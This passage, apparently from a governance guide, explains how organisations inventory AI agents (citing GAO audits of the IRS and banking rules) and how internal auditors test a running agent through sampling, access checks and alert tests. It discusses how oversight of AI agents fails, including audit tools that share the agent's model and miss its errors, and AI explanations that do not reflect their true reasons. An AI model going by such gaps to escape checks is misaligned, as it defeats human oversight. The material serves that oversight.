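A long form can discourage people from declaring a system. In 2025 the IRS accepted entries that gave little more than a name, a contact and a business unit, because officials preferred a partial entry to none. Accepting partial entries is sensible at first, as long as somebody follows up for the missing details. A firm could require the owner, purpose and permissions immediately, and the other fields before it gives the system access to payments or customer records.

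### Where firms look for AI systems

No single source of information reveals every system, so a firm has to combine several.

| Where to look | What it can reveal | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Staff declarations | What a tool is for and who relies on it | Agents whose owners have left, and tools that staff hide or do not recognise as AI |
| Purchasing records | AI that the firm has ordered but not yet started using | Free trials, features added to existing software, and contracts that never mention AI |
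| Billing | Subscriptions and usage charges that continue after the user has left | Agents included in the price of other software |
| Account and credential logs | Agents that log in to the firm's systems, and which systems they use | Agents that borrow a person's account or a shared one |
| Network traffic | Connections from the firm's network to AI suppliers | Agents that run entirely on a supplier's servers |
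| Code searches | Programs written in-house that call an AI model | Bought agents, and agents that staff build without writing code |

The IRS had trouble with the first two methods. It uses a contractor, ID.me, to verify taxpayers' identities, and officials told GAO they had not known that the contractor used AI, so they could not have declared it. The agency's criminal investigators knew about their contracted AI tools, which gather online information for building cases, but left them out of the inventory. They said that the rules on commercial tools had been unclear and that entries might have revealed sensitive information to people outside law enforcement. GAO suggested putting a brief description in the main inventory and keeping the details in a separate one, which would also suit a firm with confidential projects.

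As of May 2025, the IRS had not tried to review its existing contracts for AI. Procurement officials warned that a keyword search could miss systems, because contracts tend to describe the result the agency wants rather than the technology that will produce it. GAO thought the agency's AI governance team could have suggested better search terms. GAO also noted that the IRS already had software that uses AI to search the full text of contracts, and had listed it in its AI inventory.

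Many firms already keep registers of their servers, applications and user accounts, but Baum gives several reasons why their AI agents often don't appear in them. An agent that runs as a scheduled task inside a rented software service has no server of its own, so the equipment register omits it. One application may contain ten AI features that each use data differently, but the application register lists it only once. An agent that acts through an employee's account looks like that employee, and the account register does not show that software is using her permissions 200 times an hour. Baum profits if companies find this worrying, but an administrator can test the explanation by looking up a few known agents in each register.

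*Governing at Machine Speed* (Bokkasam and Durgalakshmi, 2026) proposes a program that would continuously scan network traffic, access grants, browser extensions and connections between software services. It would recognise unfamiliar AI by patterns such as response speed and add each discovery to the inventory. The proposal is theoretical, so nobody knows how many agents the program would miss or how many ordinary programs it would mistake for AI. A person would still have to add each agent's purpose and, for an orphaned agent, an owner.

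It probably makes sense to search the credential logs and bills before questioning staff. An employee may not remember an agent when filling in a form about the AI systems she uses, but she may well recognise it when shown an account name and a monthly charge. She is also more likely to answer honestly if the firm does not punish people for what they declare.

### Estimating how many systems are missing

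A firm can use the overlap between two lists to estimate how many systems it has not found. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake the same way, by marking the fish in one catch and counting the marked ones in the next.

Suppose a firm finds 120 AI systems in its credential logs and 90 in its billing records, and 60 of them are on both lists. It has found 120 + 90 − 60 = 150 different systems. The logs contained 60 of the 90 billed systems, or two-thirds. If they also contain two-thirds of all the firm's systems, then 120 is two-thirds of the total:

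120 × 90 / 60 = 180

The firm would therefore have about 30 systems still to find. Even if the method's assumptions hold, this estimate is uncertain because of chance. A standard formula gives a 95% range of about 161 to 198 systems in total, so about 11 to 48 could be missing.

The main assumption, which is rarely true, is that a system in the billing records is no more likely than any other to appear in the logs. An agent that the IT department sets up usually has both its own bill and its own login, while one that an employee sets up informally may well have neither. The next table shows how far this can distort the estimate.

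| | Systems running | In credential logs | In billing | On both lists | Found |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Set up by the IT department | 100 | 90 | 60 | 54 | 96 |
| Improvised by staff | 150 | 30 | 30 | 6 | 54 |
| Total | 250 | 120 | 90 | 60 | 150 |

The firm sees the same totals as before and again estimates that it runs 180 systems, but it actually runs 250 and has missed 100 of them. The two lists overlap heavily because the same kind of system is likely to appear on both, and the firm mistakes this overlap for good coverage.

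If the firm can tell the two kinds apart, it can estimate each separately, which gives 90 × 60 / 54 = 100 and 30 × 30 / 6 = 150, for a correct total of 250. But no calculation from these lists can count agents that neither list could contain. If the firm also ran 50 agents like the wholesaler's delivery-date agent, which had no bill and no login of its own, it would have 300 systems, but every figure from the logs and bills would stay the same.

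The estimate can also be too high. A bill may give a supplier's name where the log gives an account number, and if staff therefore fail to match ten of the 60 shared systems, the estimate rises to 120 × 90 / 50 = 216. The same error occurs if the two lists tend to cover different kinds of system, for example if the bills mostly show agents the company bought and the logs mostly show agents it built.

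A thorough search of a few randomly chosen departments avoids some of these problems. Suppose the firm picks five of its 50 departments, interviews everyone in them and goes through all their software. It finds 25 systems, 15 of which were among the 150 on its lists. The lists therefore cover about 60% of systems, which suggests a total of 250. With only 25 systems, the range is wide, from about 200 to 370, and wider still if agents cluster in certain departments. Even so, a firm that had believed it was missing 30 systems would learn that it was probably missing many more.

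### Keeping the inventory up to date

An inventory starts to go out of date as soon as it is finished, because owners change jobs and agents acquire new uses. Some software can automatically update an agent's listed owner. Microsoft's Entra, which manages logins, can give each agent its own identity. Microsoft requires every such identity to have a "sponsor", who decides whether the agent is still needed and what it may access. Microsoft says that when a sponsor leaves the organisation, sponsorship passes automatically to the sponsor's manager.

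This keeps a current employee's name in the record, but Microsoft's *Configure Lifecycle Workflows for Sponsor Mover/Leaver Scenarios* warns that the transfer happens silently unless a firm sets up notifications. The agent keeps all its permissions, and the manager may not know that they are now responsible for it. Microsoft's documents also leave some doubt about how much of this is automatic, since the setup instructions list the transfer as a task for an administrator to add to a workflow. A firm could find out by making a test account the sponsor of a harmless agent and then recording the account's holder as having left.

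Job changes need the same treatment as departures. A rule that reacted only when people left would have kept the wholesaler's analyst as the invoice agent's owner after she moved to sales. Microsoft's workflows can also respond to job changes if an administrator sets them up to.

Firms can also make a group the sponsor, which gives every member the sponsor's rights. The agent can then still have a sponsor after any one member leaves, but each member may rely on the others to look after it.

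Automatic transfer depends on other records being correct. judeper's *Troubleshooting — Control 2.26*, an individual's guide to running Microsoft's controls, explains what to do when the link to the personnel system breaks and the software stops detecting departures, or when a search for orphaned agents returns an empty or outdated list. In a companion guide, judeper adds that organisations without the right licences get an empty list and no error message. An administrator could easily mistake that for proof that the firm has no orphaned agents. To guard against this, a firm could keep one harmless agent without an owner and check that every search finds it.

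Each tool also covers only certain agents. Pentyala (2026) describes another Microsoft rule, which finds agents without a valid owner and reassigns them in bulk to the former owner's manager. The rule works only for agents made with Microsoft 365 Copilot Agent Builder. A firm that uses agents from several suppliers would need a separate arrangement for the rest.

Expiry dates work even if nobody notices that an owner has left. In Microsoft's system, a firm can grant an agent access until a certain date. The sponsor receives a notice as the date approaches and can ask for an extension, which may require a new approval. If the sponsor does nothing, the agent loses its access, whereas a forgotten agent with no expiry date keeps running until somebody acts.

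Suppose access expires after 90 days unless renewed, and owners are equally likely to leave at any point in that period. If nobody else renews the access, an orphaned agent keeps it for 45 days on average and 90 at most. The invoice agent ran for about eight months after the analyst changed jobs. A 90-day limit could have stopped it before the haulier's contract changed, if she had let its access lapse.

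Expiry can also stop an agent that people still need. If the owner of an agent that pays suppliers is on holiday when the renewal notice arrives, the payments stop. The firm can reduce this risk by also sending the notice to a deputy, and by pausing an expired agent before deleting it so that staff can restart it within minutes. Preventing owners from renewing everything without looking, which would make renewal another nominal review, is harder. Asking the owner to state what the agent did in the past quarter would at least make her look at its records. Microsoft (2026) told customers in May that organisations still handled these periodic reviews manually but that it planned to automate more of them.

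A firm that no longer needs an agent should retire it in a fixed order. The owner warns the people listed as depending on the agent, then pauses it long enough for occasional users to notice, which may mean a full quarter. The owner then cancels the agent's credentials, so that any overlooked copy can no longer log in, and deletes the agent. A colleague checks the logs for further activity. The firm should keep the agent's inventory entry and mark it as retired, because someone who finds traces of the agent in old records may need to know what it was.

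Mass departures put the most strain on an inventory because they leave many systems without an owner and also remove the people who would update the entries. When the IRS lost large numbers of staff in 2025, its inventory team also shrank and suspended its quality reviews of the entries. By June, the inventory listed nine uses of AI as permanently retired and 14 as paused. GAO thought these numbers might be too low and reported that the remaining staff could have trouble telling which projects were still active.

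### What the rules require

The main inventory rules cover banks, securities traders and governments, and they differ on whether AI agents count.

From 2011, the leading American guidance for banks was SR 11-7, a letter the Federal Reserve wrote jointly with another regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC). It told banks to keep a firm-wide inventory of the quantitative models they were using, were developing or had recently retired. Each entry was to include the model's purpose, inputs and restrictions, the people responsible for it, the dates of past and planned tests, and how long the model should remain valid. These items cover much of the table at the start of this section.

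Bank regulators replaced the letter on 17 April 2026. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) calls keeping comprehensive information on models "common industry practice" and says an effective inventory contains enough information to understand the models' risks. It no longer lists the fields or mentions recently retired models. The guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Regulators will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, but they can still act if poor model management leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law.

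A footnote in the guidance excludes generative AI and AI agents because they are "novel and rapidly evolving", and leaves each bank to decide how to control them. A large bank following the guidance might therefore list the statistical model that scores loan applications but omit the agent that gathers the documents, runs the model and writes to the applicant. The regulators said in OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) that they would soon ask for information on banks' use of AI, including agents. CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026), a consultancy's note, still described this request as "planned" on 9 July.

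The difficulty of testing agents is a reasonable argument for leaving them out of guidance that is mostly about testing, but a much weaker one for leaving them out of the inventory. A bank can compare a credit model's predictions with how many borrowers later defaulted, but it has no equally simple test for an agent that does something different each time. It can still record who owns the agent without knowing how to test it.

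The European rules on algorithmic trading avoid the problem by defining the activity instead of the technology. They apply when a computer algorithm decides things such as the timing, price or quantity of an order with little or no human involvement, so they would cover an AI agent that placed such orders. The EU regulation RTS 6 requires investment firms to be able to cancel all their outstanding orders immediately in an emergency. They must also be able to identify the algorithm behind each order and the trader, desk or client responsible for it, which would be very hard without an up-to-date list. Knight Capital's staff could not quickly trace their growing position or stop the router that was causing it. Britain carried RTS 6 into its own law when it left the EU. The Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises British banks, also said in a 2018 statement, SS5/18, that it expects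 firms to keep inventories of their trading algorithms and of the controls on them.

The AI Risk Management Framework, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology published in 2023, is voluntary guidance for any kind of organisation. It recommends that organisations have a way to inventory their AI systems, allocate resources to it according to their risk priorities, and have a process for retiring systems safely. Each organisation decides what its inventory records and how to find the systems that belong in it.

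US federal agencies have to publish an inventory of their uses of AI every year. A presidential order introduced the requirement in December 2020, and Congress made it law in 2022. The government's current guidance on these inventories uses a definition of AI from a 2019 defence act. That definition, which GAO reproduces, includes "an intelligent software agent". The government therefore counts agents in its own inventories, although its guidance to banks leaves them out.

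The published lists are much shorter than the internal ones. Agencies may withhold sensitive uses, some research and some common commercial products. In December 2024 the IRS published 49 uses of AI, while its internal inventory had 107. The exemption for commercial products could also keep agents that come with ordinary office software off the published lists.

### What auditors found

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (December 2023), the most widely quoted check of AI inventories, reported that only five of 20 federal agencies had given comprehensive information about their uses of AI. "Comprehensive" is easy to misread here. It means that the five had properly filled in the entries they submitted, not that they had listed every system. GAO compared the inventories with the official instructions and looked for blanks, duplicates and obvious mistakes. None of those tests would reveal an unlisted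 system, so an agency could have passed with half of its systems missing.

The other 15 inventories had basic faults. According to Global Government Forum's *US agencies lack ‘comprehensive and accurate’ AI inventories, GAO report finds*, 13 agencies omitted required information such as the office responsible, a contact person or whether the system was in use. Two inventories included systems that the agencies later decided were not AI. Most of the roughly 1,200 entries were for planned uses, and only about 200 were for AI already in use.

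GAO told all 15 agencies to correct their inventories. According to its follow-up notes from March to August 2024, at least 12 had still not done so to its satisfaction. The Department of Homeland Security sent a newer inventory that still had gaps. The Department of Transportation had used the previous year's instructions to prepare its inventory, and the Environmental Protection Agency said it had updated its inventory but did not provide a copy. Part of the delay occurred because some agencies were waiting for the government to issue new instructions on what to report.

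GAO's audit of the IRS went further by also looking for systems missing from the inventory. The inventory listed 126 active uses of AI in June 2025, up from ten in August 2022. GAO found at least one fault in 62 entries. More than a quarter of the listed uses had no expected benefit recorded, and nearly 10% had no record of whether the system was active or how far its development had progressed.

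Many entries had also been added late. Forty-three of the listed uses had begun before the agency first published an inventory in August 2022 but did not enter the internal inventory until 2023 or later. Staff began work in November 2022 on a tool for spotting employees and other users who might misuse the agency's computer systems, but it did not appear in the inventory until June 2025. Officials attributed some of the delays to changing definitions and the time it took to tell staff about the rules.

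According to MeriTalk, GAO found that the Small Business Administration, a federal agency that supports small firms, had failed to publish an AI inventory for any year from 2021 to 2024. The agency published its first in March 2026, listing seven uses, all in early development. ExecutiveGov reports that in 2024 a senator asked why the agency reported no AI even though officials had publicly described using it to detect fraud in loan programmes. GAO recommended that the agency write procedures and assign responsibility for the inventory, and the agency agreed.

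Changes in the size of an AI inventory are hard to interpret. GAO counted 178 uses of AI at the Department of Energy in 2023 and 79 in 2024, while the count for the Department of Veterans Affairs rose from 40 to 229. The Department of Energy may have retired projects, or it may have changed what it counted. IRS officials said that federal guidance required agencies to list every regression model, a common statistical tool, in 2023 but not in 2024. A similar change of definition at a company could make it look as if staff had shut down dozens of agents.

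The Dutch national auditor asked government organisations directly about their AI systems, and 70 of them reported 433 systems (Algemene Rekenkamer, *Focus op AI bij de rijksoverheid*, 2024). None said it was using a system prohibited by the EU's AI Act, but a few said they were not certain, which means they did not fully know what they were running. DutchNews' *Government use of AI unregulated and open to risk* (2024) adds that about half of the systems, which included some that organisations had only tested, had not had a proper risk assessment.

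Few of the Dutch systems appeared in the government's public register of algorithms. In written questions, members of the Eerste Kamer, the Dutch senate, cited the audit as finding that the register included only 5% of high-risk systems. Organisations reported 433 systems to the auditor but registered few of them, which suggests that they can often name their systems when an auditor asks but do not keep the register current on their own.

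A survey that asks only about high-risk systems can miss those that respondents consider harmless. A 2023 California law orders the state's Department of Technology to compile an inventory of high-risk automated decision systems in state agencies, and in 2025 the department reported that there were none. The law covers systems that assist or replace human judgment in decisions with serious effects on people, in areas such as employment and criminal justice. Journalists at CalMatters pointed out that the state had used software to score prisoners' risk of reoffending and to flag unemployment claims as possible fraud. The department had relied on the agencies' own answers. If it had asked them to list every automated decision system and then classified the risks itself, it could have seen which systems they considered harmless and why.

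Two Australian reviews looked at how organisations govern AI more generally. In 2025 the Australian National Audit Office judged the tax office's arrangements for adopting AI only partly effective. In 2024 the financial regulator, ASIC, reviewed 23 financial firms and warned that some were adopting AI faster than they were updating their controls.

Almost all of these checks cover public bodies, whose inventories national auditors can examine. Evidence on private firms comes mostly from surveys by companies that sell inventory software, and many firms may do better or worse than the IRS.

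### Whether inventories are just paperwork

Many managers will suspect that an inventory mainly produces paperwork, and the experience of federal agencies partly supports them. Agencies left the field for the responsible office blank. The IRS accepted nearly empty entries, and its quality reviews were among the first activities it cut when staff became scarce. An inventory can also do harm if a board sees a long list and assumes that somebody is monitoring every system on it. None of the audits above measured whether organisations with better inventories had fewer accidents or detected problems sooner.

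The cost need not be high, though. If the wholesaler has 20 agents, and each entry takes an hour to write and half an hour a quarter to keep current, the inventory would cost €3,600 in the first year at €60 an hour. The forgotten invoice agent cost the wholesaler €52,800, so the inventory would pay for itself if it prevented one such loss every 14 years. Finding the agents would cost extra, and the inventory would save nothing if nobody used it.

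People use an inventory when it saves them work. Two IRS business units each have an AI tool that analyses the same tax form to find issues for audit. Officials responsible for one of the tools told GAO that they might have avoided building a newer tool from scratch if they had known about the other unit's work, but they had begun before the inventory existed. At least six more IRS tools, from different suppliers, extracted data from paper tax forms. Managers who check the inventory before paying for another such tool have their own reason to want it accurate.

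A firm can also require an inventory entry before staff get something they need. If the IT department issues an agent's login only when the inventory names an owner and a purpose, nobody has to chase staff for those details. But if the login takes too long, staff will find a way around the requirement, as the wholesaler's buyer did. To prevent this, the firm would have to issue logins for low-risk agents within minutes and stop letting agents use shared accounts.

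Inventories should drop the fields that nobody uses. More than a quarter of the uses in the IRS inventory lacked a statement of benefits. Such a statement may matter for deciding what to fund, but it would not help anyone stop a faulty system. A firm could learn which fields are worth keeping by running drills in which staff try to stop an agent with only its inventory entry to start from, and noting what they had to look up elsewhere. It could also compare how long the drills take for agents with full entries and for agents with only a name and a contact. If the full entries save no time, the extra fields are just paperwork at that firm, as some managers say.

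## How internal audit tests a running AI system

An AI agent's inventory entry relies on information from the agent's owner, so internal auditors check whether the agent works as the entry describes. They often read the same logs as the people who monitor the agent for faults, but they do so to test whether that monitoring would catch them. *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023) describes a similar division of work in reporting to the board. The chief risk officer tells the board how large the risks are, and the head of internal audit tells it how far to trust that report. Non-executive directors need this second opinion because they work part-time and otherwise depend on what executives choose to tell them.

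The head of internal audit proposes a plan of audits, typically for the next 12 months, and the board approves it, so a manager who wants to keep auditors away from an agent has to persuade the board. Under the IIA's *Global Internal Audit Standards* (2024), another competent person should be able to repeat the work from the auditor's records and reach the same result, which isn't possible when a supervisor glances at a dashboard, sees nothing wrong and leaves no record.

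According to the IIA's *The IPPF*, the institute issued these standards on 9 January 2024, and they took effect a year later. *Standards Update*, a side-by-side comparison with the 2016 text, shows that the statement of purpose now names the board and includes the word "independent", while the old mission statement did neither.

The standards cover all kinds of audits. For AI, the IIA (2024) offers a separate Artificial Intelligence Auditing Framework, which helps auditors identify risks and the controls that manage them. The current version dates from September 2024, and IIA Belgium's *IIA AI Knowledge Center* (2026) announced new tools for applying it in August 2026. ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors, added guidance on auditing AI to the fifth edition of its own framework in February 2026.

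### Choosing the agent and checking its access

The furniture retailer in the earlier example had three weak signs that it was neglecting its refund agent. Together, they implied a 63% probability of neglect. An audit would save about €10,000 if the suspicion was right, so its expected saving is about €6,300, compared with a cost of €5,000.

The retailer's auditor compares this with the other agents she could examine and decides to start with the refund agent. The agent that sorts product photographs has an 80% chance of being neglected, but an audit would save only €500 if it were, so auditing it is worth €400. The agent that sets prices has only a 5% chance of being neglected, but the possible saving is €100,000, so auditing it is worth €5,000, which is what the audit would cost.

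Next, she compares the agent's permissions with its stated purpose. According to the inventory, the agent decides refund requests and needs a supervisor's approval for refunds over €100. She takes the list of permissions from the payment and customer systems rather than from the agent's owner, who may remember only the permissions in the original request. The list shows that the agent can also issue gift vouchers without a supervisor's approval, although its purpose does not require it to issue them.

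The auditor also checks what enforces the €100 limit. If it is only a line in the agent's instructions, the agent could misread it. She uses a test account with the agent's permissions to request a €101 refund without approval, and the payment system rejects it.

### How many decisions to sample

The agent decided 12,000 requests between July and September, far too many for the auditor to redo. If it gets a fraction p of its decisions wrong, n decisions picked at random are all right with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one fault, she needs this probability to be no more than 5%, which gives:

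n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

The table assumes that each decision takes ten minutes to examine, at €60 an hour.

| Share of decisions that are wrong | Sample for a 95% chance of seeing one | Cost |
|---|---:|---:|
| 5% | 59 | €590 |
| 1% | 299 | €2,990 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | €29,950 |

The auditor chooses 299 decisions. If she finds no faults in them, the agent could still be making some, but probably in fewer than 1% of its decisions. The formula assumes that she recognises every fault she sees. If she recognises only 80%, she needs 373 decisions for the same chance. She has to pick the decisions at random herself, because an owner could leave out the embarrassing ones.

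Random samples work badly for rare, severe faults. Suppose that three of the 12,000 refunds went to a stranger's bank account. A sample of 299 has only a 7% chance of including any of them. To raise that to 95%, the auditor would need to check about 7,600 refunds, at a cost of €76,000. But the retailer's records show that 80 refunds went to a different account from the one that paid for the furniture. If the three are among them, she can find them all by checking those 80, for €800.

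A targeted sample finds only the kind of fault the auditor thought of, and its error rate can't be applied to the agent's other decisions, so she needs a random sample as well. She can also try to provoke severe faults in a test copy of the agent, for instance by reusing a photograph of a broken chair that was submitted with someone else's claim.

### From the sample to the repair

For each of the 299 decisions, the auditor follows the customer's request through to the result. She looks at the rules the agent had that day, the records it opened, its decision, any approval and the payment on the bank statement. She then picks some refunds from the bank statement and traces them back to the request, because starting only from requests would miss any payment that nobody requested.

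The auditor does not accept the agent's account of its reasons as evidence. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) point out in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* that an AI system will produce a plausible explanation when asked, but that the explanation has no necessary connection with the truth.

An experienced colleague from customer service then decides the same 299 requests without seeing the agent's answers, so that they don't sway him. He disagrees with the agent on nine requests. The rules allow either answer in three of these, and the agent is wrong in the other six, an error rate of 2%. The formula used earlier for planted errors gives a likely range of 0.9% to 4.3%.

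Five of the six errors have the same cause. On 1 August the retailer began giving customers 30 days instead of 14 to report damage, but the agent still applies the old limit. The agent's owner had said she was waiting for these new rules, which the legal department had published on the staff website without telling anyone directly. The auditor searches the records for refusals since 1 August where the customer reported damage 15 to 30 days after delivery, and finds 210.

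The agent sends the supervisor only the refunds it proposes to pay and sends refusals straight to the customer, so she could not have caught these errors. Her quarter without a single override had nothing to do with this fault, although it had looked suspicious. The auditor would have to plant errors among the requests she does get to find out whether she reads them.

The auditor also tests whether alerts reach a person. The agent's monitoring software should warn the owner's team if refunds exceed €5,000 in an hour. She exceeds that limit in the test copy, once on a Tuesday afternoon and once on a Saturday night, without telling the team when. Somebody answers the first alert within 20 minutes. The second goes to the phone of an employee who left in May, and nobody responds until Monday.

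For each finding, the auditor's report states what should have happened, what did happen, why, and what harm resulted. The report goes to the managers responsible, and the board gets a summary. The managers agree to a fix for each finding, and the auditor decides how to check it.

| Finding | Agreed repair | Retest |
|---|---|---|
| The agent applies an old time limit | Load the new rules, reopen the 210 cases and have the legal department notify owners of changes | Redo 59 new decisions about damage reported after 15 to 30 days, and look for the overdue payments on the bank statement |
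| Nobody checks refusals | The supervisor reviews 20 random refusals a week | Redo some of the refusals she has reviewed |
| Weekend alerts reach nobody | Send them to whoever is on call | Trigger another alert on a weekend the team does not know about |
| The agent can issue vouchers | Remove the permission | Try to issue a voucher from the agent's account |

In November the owner reports that all four repairs are complete. The auditor tries to issue a voucher and succeeds, because the IT department removed the permission from the test copy but forgot to remove it from the running agent. She keeps that finding open. If she had accepted the owner's word, the board would have believed the problem was fixed.

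### Auditing a product and auditing a company

In *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (2020), Raji, Smart and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google, proposed a procedure for a company's own staff to audit an AI product throughout its development. They wanted companies to find harmful faults before launch. Outside auditors usually found them afterwards and could examine only a system's outputs. They described auditing as "boring, slow, meticulous and methodical", and thought AI development needed some of those qualities.

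This audit procedure has five stages. Auditors first establish what the system is for and whom it could harm (scoping), then who built it and how its parts fit together (mapping). Next, they collect the documents the developers should have written, such as descriptions of the training data, and sometimes have to write missing ones themselves. They then test the system, starting with the failures they consider most likely and most serious. Finally, they compare the results with the company's stated principles and agree with the engineers on repairs. Throughout, they keep a file that would let someone else reconstruct the main decisions.

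Raji and colleagues illustrate this with an invented consultancy that has two clients. One wants a photo booth that takes a picture when people smile. The auditors find that 78% of the faces in the training data belong to people under 46, and the consultancy could train the model on more varied faces before launch. The other client wants software to screen reports of child abuse, where a missed case could end in a child's death and a false alarm could separate a family. The consultancy might reasonably abandon that project.

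These examples show how an audit might go, but not whether the procedure finds more faults than ordinary quality checks. An audit before launch would have missed the refund agent's main fault, because the 14-day limit was correct until August. Raji and colleagues recommend testing products after launch too, but do not say how a company should choose which systems to audit.

Raji and colleagues use "internal audit" to mean employees examining one of their company's products, while Schuett uses it to mean a permanent unit that reports to the board and evaluates how the whole company manages risk. An audit of the refund agent alone could end once the agent had the new time limit. Schuett's unit would also check whether the legal department had failed to tell other agents' owners about other new rules.

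He argues that the companies developing the most advanced AI models need such a unit. Judging from public information, none of them seemed to have one when he wrote. The unit could check whether a developer's safety tests are reliable and whether the company keeps its own safety commitments. Some of those commitments would require the company to pause development, and because a pause is so expensive, the people involved have a strong incentive to conclude that it is unnecessary.

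Schuett also suggests that employees could take concerns to internal audit, which could pass them to the board. The two OpenAI employees who reportedly wrote to executives about unmonitored tests were warning people who wanted the tests finished quickly, so going to internal audit might have helped. But it would not have guaranteed action, since other security concerns at OpenAI reportedly did reach the board.

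### Who performs the audit, and what they may see

*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) describes the practical choices involved in carrying out Schuett's proposal and divides audits into three levels. The table applies these levels to the refund agent and gives the paper's ratings, which are judgments about AI developers rather than measurements.

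| Level | A question about the refund agent | How quickly findings go out of date | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Can the AI model recognise damage in photographs? | Quickly | High |
| System | Do the permissions, logs and alerts work? | Moderately | Medium |
| Governance | Who tells the owner about new rules, and who can overrule her? | Slowly | Low |

Governance audits cost little because they consist mostly of interviews and reading, but a company can score well on one even if its controls don't work. Gomez and colleagues give the example of the credit agency Equifax. It had risk registers and written procedures for handling incidents, but in 2017 attackers broke into its systems through a known weakness that it had not repaired. A system audit can show that the retailer would notice a surge in refunds, but not how often the model causes one.

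A company can employ its own auditors, hire an outside firm, or do both. Its own auditors know the systems and can follow a repair over months, but outsiders may suspect them of going easy on colleagues. An outside firm can start quickly and has audited other companies, but it knows less about how the work is really done, and the company may have to share sensitive data with it. The arrangement can change as a company grows. The British bank Monzo outsourced its internal audit in 2018 and did most of it in-house by 2024.

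Gomez and colleagues prefer AI developers to have an internal head of audit who brings in outside specialists when necessary. Engineers who move into the audit team would have to wait before auditing controls they had helped design.

An auditor's conclusions can be no stronger than the evidence she sees. Policies and organisation charts show what the company intended. Written procedures and system documentation show whether the controls could work as designed, but she needs interviews, incident records and logs to learn whether they do work. The IIA's standards call for auditors to have unrestricted access to whatever they need. At an AI developer, this could include a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), and a thief who copied them could do great harm. Gomez and colleagues therefore suggest giving auditors access in monitored, time-limited sessions in secure rooms.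 If the auditor still cannot see something important, her report should state that it offers only limited assurance.

### How often to audit a system that changes every week

Gomez and colleagues report that the IIA's standards require a new risk assessment for the audit plan at least once a year, while the accompanying guidance recommends reviewing it every quarter. The standards set no fixed interval for auditing a particular system. Companies typically audit high-risk areas once a year and low-risk ones every two or three years.

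An agent whose model, instructions or tools change weekly goes through 13 versions in a quarter. If the auditor's 299 decisions are spread evenly over the quarter, she tests 23 from each version. She would have a 69% chance of seeing at least one error from a version that got 5% of its decisions wrong, but only a 21% chance if it got 1% wrong. A sample large enough for the whole quarter can therefore be far too small to test the version now running.

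To compare schedules, suppose once a year, at a random time, a change introduces a fault that costs €1,000 a week until an audit finds it. An audit costs €5,000 and always finds the fault. Automated daily checks cost €10,000 a year and catch 70% of such faults within a day. The rest remain until the annual audit.

| Schedule | Expected cost of the fault | Cost of checking | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
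| Annual audit | €26,000 | €5,000 | €31,000 |
| Quarterly audit | €6,500 | €20,000 | €26,500 |
| Daily automated checks and an annual audit | €7,900 | €15,000 | €22,900 |

The automated checks are the cheapest option here only if they catch more than about 56% of the faults. Below that, quarterly audits are cheaper. If the fault cost only €200 a week, an annual audit alone would be cheapest, at €10,200 in total. The figures also leave out the time the agent's owner and her colleagues spend answering the auditor's questions. Gomez and colleagues consider this as serious a limit on frequent audits as the auditors' own time.

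The firm could also audit after important changes instead of waiting for a scheduled date. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo 2026) proposes a rule for government agencies that specifies which updates to an AI system are important enough to require a new official procedure. A company could similarly require an audit whenever an agent gets a new model or permission to spend money. Gomez and colleagues describe rapid reviews that take six to eight weeks, but a system that changes weekly would change several times before one finished. A rule triggered by software changes would also have missed the refund agent's fault and the wholesaler's fuel surcharge, because in both cases the agent stayed the same while the company's rules or contracts changed.

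Auditors increasingly have AI tools that could check every decision instead of a sample. This removes sampling error, but the tool can make the same errors as the agent, like the automated payment checker in the earlier example. Suppose the refund agent makes 240 errors in 12,000 decisions, and the audit tool runs on the same AI model. The tool misses half of the errors because it makes the same mistakes, and it catches 80% of the rest. It will report 96 errors, a rate of 0.8% instead of the true 2%, and checking more decisions will not correct this. If a person redoes 299 randomly chosen decisions that the tool passed, there is a 97% chance of finding at least one error that it missed.

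The audit tool needs its own owner, inventory entry and checks, and any software that checked it would need them too. Gomez and colleagues cite a warning that this chain of checks could continue without end. In practice, a person has to take responsibility at some point. The IIA's *AI Prompting for Internal Auditors* makes auditors responsible for ensuring their use of AI follows their organisation's rules.

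### Whether internal audit prevents failures

Nearly all the evidence on internal audit comes from finance and ordinary corporate controls. Schuett cites studies that associate it with better financial performance, stronger internal controls, better fraud prevention and lower perceived risk. Another study he cites found that internal audits of IT can improve information security. He knew of no research on how well internal audit works at the leading AI developers, and none of them seemed to have an internal audit team to study.

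These associations are encouraging, but well-run companies are probably more willing to pay for good auditors, and they would have fewer failures anyway. Managers may also feel safer after an audit whether or not the risk has fallen. Raji and colleagues consider internal audits effective at controlling risk in industries such as aviation and pharmaceuticals, but those industries also have regulators and outside inspections, so it is hard to tell how much internal audit contributes to their safety.

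A company with many agents could test for itself whether audits reduce errors. Its auditors cannot examine every agent in the first year, so they could choose at random among agents with similar risks. A year later, someone would redo an equal number of decisions from the audited and the unaudited agents. If the audited agents had made fewer errors, the audits probably helped.

### Dependence, box-ticking and scarce skills

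Internal auditors work for the company they audit. Schuett writes that senior managers often find informal ways to influence them, even when auditors formally report to the board. An auditor who hopes to move into management later, for example, may soften a finding without anyone asking her to. The usual remedies are to let only the board dismiss the head of audit and to bring in outside reviewers for the most sensitive work. Directors can also ask how often managers have had findings removed or downgraded before the report reached the board.

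Even an independent auditor can fall into box-ticking. Schuett mentions the worry that an organisation may care more about being seen to undergo audits than about their substance. Guidance can encourage this if auditors treat it as a list of documents to collect. The IIA's *Conformance Readiness Assessment* (2024), for instance, gives audit departments examples of evidence that they meet each new requirement in the standards. Such lists are useful, but a department could file all the right papers without ever redoing a decision. Raji and colleagues recommend that checklists ask people to describe how they do something, because "yes" is too easy an answer, and trying to issue the voucher worked for a similar reason.

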